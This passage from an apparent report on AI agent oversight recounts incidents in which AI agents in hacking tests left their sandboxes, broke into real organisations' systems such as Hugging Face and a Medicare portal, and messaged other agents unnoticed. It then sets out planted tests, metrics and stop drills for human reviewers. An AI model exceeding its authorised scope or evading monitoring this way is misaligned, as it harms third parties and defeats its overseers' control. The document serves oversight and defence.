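Hugging Face was also the only organisation in the table whose everyday monitoring is known to have caught the intrusion. Its discovery led to most of the later ones. Anthropic began searching its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI found the Medicare activity in a review it started after the same incident, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told the affected developers in late July, so Google's case probably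 came to light the same way. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the other incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

### Records that nobody had read

The developers had kept records of what their agents did, but had not checked them for this kind of harm. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all hacking tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents dating back to April. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it notice them sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

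Random checks would probably have missed the break-ins. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, only six of which had led to them. Reading a random 5%, about 7,000 runs, would have given a reviewer a 26% chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic instead looked for signs that a model had reached the internet, which its tests were supposed to prevent. A targeted search like this can still miss incidents in records it doesn't cover. Anthropic's first search left out a set of test sessions that included the January incident.

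The activity also looked like permitted work. Anthropic had asked its models to break into fictional companies' computers, so a reviewer would expect the record to be full of attempted break-ins. In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Only the target's address would have shown that the model had left the exercise.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity either. In another of the incidents, a public software registry's automatic security checks removed a harmful package about an hour after a model had published it, but Anthropic did not learn what its model had done until the July review.

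### When one organisation has the damage and another has the record

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and ended it two days later. The company could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published what it knew, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

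OpenAI had records of the agents but didn't know about the damage. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems, but nothing at first linked this to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and the companies realised only then that they were probably investigating the same incident.

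Tracing an action to an agent is much harder when the evidence is split like this. Reid and colleagues warn of a related problem with agents that interact across organisations, where some failures are beyond any one organisation's controls. The purchasing company could easily be in OpenAI's position. If its agent sent a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, the supplier would suffer the damage while the log stayed with the company. An outside complaint would link the damage to the log only if the person who received it knew that the agent existed and who could search its records.

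### Warnings that people saw

More reviewers wouldn't have prevented all of the delay, because some people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or didn't act on. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchange messages with other agents through a shared software store, and agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.

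On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, staff investigated another alert and found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

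In June there was a record, an alert, a link to the test and somebody who looked. The failures were in judging whether this was still permitted work and in getting the warning to people who would have stopped it. OpenAI accepts, with the benefit of hindsight, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Staff who see unusual behaviour in hacking tests every week can't treat all of it as an emergency.

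Better detectors might have made the judgement easier. The automatic reviewer from OpenAI's products had not been running in the test environment. OpenAI later ran it on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But OpenAI already knew which records contained the attack, and the check doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised in ordinary tests.

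### From knowing to telling

The Medicare case shows how much time can pass between discovering an incident and telling the affected organisation. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened, but didn't email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the whole delay from 18 June, the date of the incident in the United States.

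The email went to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they read it almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office heard about it on 19 September. OpenAI accounted for about 83 of the 88 days between the agent's access and the portal's closure, so the 36 hours were a small part of the delay. A daily check is still slow for security warnings, and a minister conceded that the agency could handle the inbox better.

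The government called the impact relatively minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. But nobody knew this for certain until someone investigated, and the portal's weakness remained for 12 weeks, during which other people could have found it.

Waiting to tell the public about a weakness is sometimes justified, because publishing details before its owner has fixed it helps attackers. That doesn't justify waiting to tell the owner. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google gave a different reason for not announcing its incidents. Google said its safety checks had worked as intended, since the model stopped by itself in each case. The model had already got into the companies' systems by then. Google did contact the companies, so its silence mainly affected other organisations that could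 have checked for the same fault.

The table probably misrepresents typical delays, because companies rarely publish incidents that they notice and fix within minutes, and they cannot publish incidents that they never notice.

### A case from outside the AI developers

Ordinary companies have published much less. The best-documented case is in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Deloitte wrote a $439,000 report on welfare compliance for an Australian government department, and in August 2025 academics found that it cited works that don't exist and misattributed a legal quotation. Deloitte later acknowledged making limited use of generative AI, issued a corrected version and refunded part of the fee.

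The case is only partly comparable, because no AI agent took an action and there was no security breach. But checking failed in a similar way. An invented reference looks real until somebody looks it up, and the people who did so were from outside both Deloitte and the department. Outsiders could read the document that contained the errors, whereas they cannot read the purchasing company's supplier records and would notice a forged change there only when a payment failed to arrive.

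### What IBM's incident figures can show

IBM's survey of 2,000 technology executives gives a rough idea of how many problems companies notice. According to ITPro, their organisations had an average of 54 AI agent incidents in the previous year, meaning unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. About 17% of these, or nine a year per organisation, were of high severity and took more than four hours to contain. ITPro also reports that 37% of incidents led to data exposure or a security breach, 33% to failures that spread to other systems, and 17% to compliance problems. From ITPro's wording, these seem to be percentages of the high-severity incidents only, which would mean about three data exposures or security breaches a year per organisation.

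The figure of 54 leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. The four hours cover only the time people took to contain an incident once they knew about it, so a fraud that went unnoticed for three months and was then contained in ten minutes might not count as severe.

Organisations that build controls into their AI systems reported 25% fewer incidents than those that rely on manual governance. The 25% difference may not be the share of incidents the controls prevent, because organisations can only report the incidents they find. Better monitoring therefore raises the count, and a company with no monitoring could report none. If organisations with built-in controls also monitor better, the controls could reduce incidents by more than 25%.

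It could also be smaller, because the two groups differ in other ways. Companies with built-in controls had 16 times as many agents and 18% higher operating margins. Richer companies can afford better engineers and suppliers as well as better controls. Companies whose agents rarely cause trouble may also feel safe enough to replace manual checks with automatic ones, in which case the low number of incidents led to the automatic controls.

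If the 25% refers to total incidents, organisations with built-in controls had about 95% fewer incidents per agent, because they ran 16 times as many agents (0.75 divided by 16 is about 0.05). Controls alone are unlikely to explain such a gap. These organisations probably run many small agents that can do little harm, or count incidents differently. A company could test how much the controls contribute by adding them to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar agents and comparing how long faults last in each half.

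## Testing whether the oversight works

A company can directly test how many harmful actions its reviewers miss by giving them some imitations of harmful actions and counting how many they stop. It can't work this out from incident counts.

### What a screen, a log and a name prove

The purchasing company can show an auditor an approval screen, a log that the agent can't edit, and a role record naming Martin Oduya. These prove that the software asks somebody before it acts, that it records actions, and that the role has a name recorded against it. All three would look the same if Oduya approved every forged change of bank details.

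*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes between how attentive people feel, what they visibly do, and whether their checking could reveal a problem. In interviews for the study, some regular AI users said they prompted and approved, caring only whether the final result worked. Approval records show that reviewers were active, and reviewers' assurances show that they feel careful, but neither shows that they would catch a problem.

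Many organisations have no established way to test whether their oversight works. In *AI Use in Cybersecurity Jumped From 50% to 78% in a Year* (2026), the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that 76% of the 536 practitioners it surveyed have a role in governing their company's AI. More than half said they had no formal audit framework for it.

### Planting imitations of harmful actions

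In a *planted test*, an auditor puts harmless imitations of harmful actions into a reviewer's normal work and counts how many the reviewer stops. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers is a good model. In each session, a vendor replaced one permission prompt with a dangerous command.

To test oversight of the purchasing agent, the auditor forges an email and writes a matching change of bank details, which the software puts in Oduya's queue as if the agent had proposed it. The change carries a hidden mark, so the software discards it whichever button he presses. The payment system also checks for the mark in case the software fails to discard the change, and no bank has issued the account number. Before the first test, the auditor approves a few fake changes and confirms that the supplier records stay the same.

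A proper check includes a phone call, so the imitation must use an invented supplier whose phone the auditor answers. If Oduya reports a suspected fraud, the auditor lets the report reach the person who should act on it, then steps in before that person calls the bank.

The method needs some changes for the other kinds of review:

- For post-hoc review, the auditor adds imitations to the reviewer's copy of the sample, which keeps the real log accurate. If the auditor spread 30 imitations among all 10,000 entries, a 5% sample would contain only one or two.
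- For flagged-activity review, the imitations go through the detector first, and the auditor keeps two counts. If the detector flags 20 of 30 and the reviewer stops 14 of those, the arrangement catches 47%. The detector missed ten and the reviewer six.
- If nobody knows who oversees the agent, the auditor can ring the switchboard as a supplier whose payment hasn't arrived, and time how long the call takes to reach someone who can search the agent's log.

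### What to plant, and how often

Obvious mistakes make the test too easy. *Looks Fine to Me* reports a programming study in which people readily identified faulty code when a visible failure drew attention to it, but often missed defects that caused no visible failure. Most of the imitation mistakes should therefore look normal. They could include a new bank account added a week after a new phone number, or a large invoice split into two, each below the $10,000 limit.

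Some planted forgeries should also arrive late on a busy day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind on how attackers might tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. The auditor can imitate both tactics by planting a forgery after a long run of ordinary requests, or by giving it a reassuring summary that the evidence contradicts.

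The auditor also has to count how many legitimate requests reviewers refuse during the test, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every imitation.

How often to test depends on the amount of real work. If reviewers approve all 10,000 of the agent's monthly actions, 30 imitations a month make up about one request in 330, so reviewers are unlikely to start expecting them. Oduya's bank changes are harder to test because he gets only about ten a week. At one imitation a week, one request in 11 would be an imitation, and planting 30 would take seven months. At ten a week, planting 30 would take three weeks, but half of his requests would be imitations, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, and he would be far more suspicious than usual.

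With so few requests, the auditor can plant a test request every week or two and investigate each miss. The company's phone records also show whether Oduya rang the suppliers whose changes he approved.

### Being fair to reviewers

A careful reviewer must be able to recognise an imitation with the information and time available. In its analysis, scalex.dev acknowledges that several commands in its game were ambiguous because players lacked context. One command opened a settings file, which exposes passwords only if the programmer keeps them there. Before using an imitation, the auditor can show it to two colleagues on the screen the reviewer will use, with no time limit. If neither can say what is wrong, the screen is inadequate, and a miss shouldn't count against the reviewer.

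The company should tell reviewers beforehand that it will run planted tests and what it will do with the results, but not when the tests will take place. Secret tests would probably damage trust once staff found out. When the auditor plants one imitation at a time, they should tell the reviewer the same day and show what gave it away. In a month-long round of 30, the auditor should wait until the end, because early feedback could change how people handle the rest. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said finding an invented article in an AI's answer "snapped me out of it", but the study couldn't show how long such alertness lasts.

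Managers should use the results to judge the arrangement, not to discipline individuals, because reviewers who fear punishment may warn each other about tests.

Reviewers may also dismiss a real attack as another test. They should therefore report every suspected forgery as if it were a real attack, and the auditor should keep a confidential list of the test forgeries so that someone can quickly check whether a reported one is a test.

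### What 4 out of 30 means

Suppose that reviewers approve all of the purchasing agent's actions and stop 4 of 30 imitations in a month. The measured catch rate is 13%. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of imitations and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 4/30 and *n* = 30, it runs from about 5% to 30%.

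This is enough to reject a manager's claim that reviewers catch 70% of such actions. If they did, they would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of stopping four or fewer.

The result doesn't show whether approving everything is better than no review, because in the earlier cost calculation it costs less only if reviewers catch more than 15%. At a 5% catch rate, review and the remaining harm would cost $220,000 a month, and at 30% they would cost $170,000, compared with $200,000 for no review. The auditor would need about 180 imitations to measure the rate to within five percentage points. The company can choose flag and hold without that precision, because flag and hold with the detector from the earlier calculation costs less than approving everything at any catch rate, as long as reviewers do equally well under both.

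The overall catch rate can hide differences between kinds of harm. If reviewers stopped 4 of 10 duplicate orders and none of 20 forged changes to bank details, their true catch rate for the forgeries is probably below about 16%.

The interval accounts only for chance variation. It is valid only if the imitations resemble real harm and each is a separate test. If one tired reviewer handled 20 of the 30, the result mostly reflects that person's performance. Even catching 30 out of 30 is consistent with a true catch rate of 89%.

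A bad result also casts doubt on past approvals. If reviewers catch 13% of forgeries, they probably approved six or seven last year for every one they refused, though the interval runs from about two to 18. The company should ring the suppliers whose bank details changed that year.

### Everyday measures and how they mislead

Between planted tests, the company can calculate several measures from its ordinary records, but all of them can look good while reviewers miss most of the harm.

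| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Approved requests as a share of those answered | It is high when the agent works well and also when reviewers click without reading |
| Time per decision | Median time between opening a request and answering it | Reviewers may leave a request open while they do something else, and a median can hide many eight-second approvals |
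| Share of decisions reversed | Decisions that someone later overturned, as a share of all decisions | It is near zero if nobody looks again, and rises when later checks improve |
| Flags left unanswered | Flags past their deadline as a share of all flags | Reviewers can bring it to zero by dismissing flags unread |
| Share of actions covered | Actions subject to some review as a share of all actions | A stationery order counts as much as a change of bank details |
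| Share of systems with a confirmed reviewer | Systems whose reviewer has confirmed the role in the past three months, as a share of listed systems | It leaves out unlisted systems, and a reviewer may confirm the role without having time for it |

Suppose the purchasing company reviews everything except changes to supplier records. These changes make up 200 of the 10,000 monthly actions, so coverage is 98%. If they include seven of the ten harmful actions, the review covers only 30% of the harmful actions. The company can avoid being misled by the overall figure if it calculates coverage separately for each type of action.

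The last measure depends on the list of systems being complete. If 95 of 100 listed systems have a confirmed reviewer, the measured share is 95%, but if another 50 systems are unlisted and have no reviewer, the true share is 63%.

The SANS Institute recommends that security teams track the precision and recall of their AI tools instead of how many they have deployed. For a detector, precision is the share of flags that are real, and recall is another name for sensitivity. A company can calculate precision from its everyday records, because reviewers find out whether each flag was real. Recall also depends on harmful actions that nobody found, so the company has to estimate it from planted tests or samples of unflagged actions.

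### Practising how to stop an agent

Recognising harm is of little use if nobody can stop the agent. In a *stop drill*, staff practise stopping it at a time they don't know in advance, while somebody records how long each step takes. The drill for the purchasing agent might begin at seven in the evening, when a clerk reports that it is sending orders to the wrong supplier. The staff then take these steps:

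1. Pause the agent. The IT duty engineer stops it from starting new actions, cancels those in its queue and pauses any other agents it has started.
2. Withdraw its credentials. Disabling the account may not be enough, because a program can stay logged in and a scheduled job may hold a copy of the agent's key. The engineer ends open sessions, replaces the keys and tries a harmless action with an old key to confirm that it fails.
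3. Keep the records. IT copies the log, the agent's instructions and the messages it has read before anyone restores a database or reinstalls the agent, which could erase evidence.
4. Undo its effects. Staff list what the agent has done since the fault began, which may be weeks before anyone noticed, and reverse what they can. In the drill, they practise on a few test orders.
5. Inform those affected. Purchasing rings the suppliers, and finance rings the bank if money has moved. This step should come earlier if outsiders have to act quickly, for example to change a leaked password.
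6. Decide who may restart the agent. That person first needs to know what caused the fault and see evidence that the repair works.

The main result is the time from the clerk's report to the agent's last action in the log, since an engineer may believe the agent has stopped while a copy keeps working. The drill should also cover how staff place urgent orders without the agent, because a manager who can't do without it will hesitate to stop it. Staff can practise on a test copy first, but they also need to stop the live agent at a quiet time, because the two may use different credentials.

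Norton (2026), vice chair of ISACA's board, says in *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have* that organisations need to know immediately who owns the risk, who has authority to intervene and how to isolate or shut down the system. The purchasing agent's role record contains this information, and the drill shows whether it works in practice at seven in the evening. The drill would also reveal that the record doesn't name anyone who may restart the agent.

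Someone also has to notice a problem before they can stop the agent. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute acknowledged that it did not monitor the agents continuously in those tests. The institute is now introducing constant monitoring.

### Why minutes matter

An agent that takes two actions a second completes 3,600 in half an hour. The purchasing agent normally takes 10,000 actions a month, or about seven every half hour if it works day and night, so a short delay in stopping it would usually do little damage. But if a fault made it repeat orders at two a second, it would complete a normal month's worth of actions in 83 minutes.

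Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through an organisation's work. A speed limit gives people more time to respond. If the software limits the purchasing agent to ten actions a minute, the agent can take no more than 300 in half an hour.

### How ready organisations are

In ISACA's AI Pulse Poll (2026), 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. According to Sims, a journalist at *Security Matters*, 59% of European respondents did not know and 21% said they could do it within half an hour. Sims takes this to suggest that in most organisations a faulty AI system could run for more than half an hour. That goes too far, because some of the 59% may have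 colleagues who could stop it within that time.

The confident answers are also doubtful. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. So at least 20% of respondents expected to halt an AI system within an hour but did not report having a process that was both documented and regularly tested.

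Press accounts differ on this figure. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* says that only 20% had "any sort of process" for shutting down or overriding AI. The 20% could include the 12%, or it could be a separate group whose process isn't regularly tested. ISACA's 12% is the better figure for readiness because it is clear what it counts.

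ISACA asked about exercises in a separate survey of 1,888 cybersecurity professionals in May 2026. *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (ISACA) gives the European results, *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) compares them with the worldwide results, and *Most Indian firms lack AI-specific cyber incident response plans* (The New Indian Express) covers India.

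| | Worldwide | Europe | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,888 | 494 | 147 |
| Have run no AI incident exercise | 64% | 71% | 49% |
| Run AI incident exercises regularly | 8% | 5% | 21% |

Infosecurity Magazine reported the 71% figure without saying that it was for Europe. In Europe, 3% had mature, formal procedures for AI incidents, and 30% had not begun to prepare a response. Worldwide, 48% had no written procedure for AI incidents or did not know of one.

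Even companies that run exercises may never have practised stopping an agent. Hinton reports that the exercises cover topics including data exposure through AI systems (24%), AI-assisted phishing or fraud (23%) and employee misuse of AI (21%). Another 17% of respondents said their organisation included AI in its general cybersecurity exercises.

Managers can have a plan and still doubt that it will work. Digital IT News' *2026 CISO Survey* reports that Sygnia, a security company, surveyed more than 600 senior security decision-makers. Of these, 99% had formal incident response plans, but 73% said their organisation would not be fully ready for a significant attack the next day. Sygnia has a commercial interest in such worries, and the question was about cyberattacks in general.

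### What to change after a failed test

The right change depends on why reviewers missed the imitations, so the auditor should go through each miss with the person who approved it. Meanwhile, the owner can suspend the permissions that could allow the most damage.

If the misses come mostly after long runs of requests, the company should send fewer requests, as Turan's simulation suggests. Microsoft argues in a consultation response, cited in the Singapore Consensus, that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people. The purchasing company could stop asking for approval of stationery orders and review a sample of them afterwards.

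Reviewers may instead have lacked a fact that would have exposed the forgery, such as the date when a phone number last changed. The company can add that fact to the screen for a random half of the reviewers and plant the same imitations in both groups. It should again count refusals of legitimate requests.

More reviewers help if each then has fewer requests and more time. Having two people approve every request helps less. If each catches 13% of bad requests and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about a quarter. In practice they may catch fewer, because the same convincing email may fool both, or each may rely on the other to check.

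If no reviewer could have recognised the harm, the company should narrow the agent's permissions, for example by having an employee enter bank details instead. Changing a setting from "allow" to "ask" isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people approved two-thirds of the overreach that their "ask" rules sent them for approval.

The auditor then repeats the test with new imitations. If reviewers stop 10 of 30 instead of 4, the measured rate has risen from 13% to 33%, but the true change could plausibly be from a 2-percentage-point fall to a 40-point rise. If they stop 20, the true rise is probably at least 29 points. The company should set the pass mark before the first test, so nobody can lower it after a disappointing result.

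If an agent needs a dangerous permission to do its job and reviewers keep failing the test, the owner should withdraw the agent from that work. The owner should do the same if repeated stop drills show that nobody can halt the agent before it could do more damage than the company can bear.
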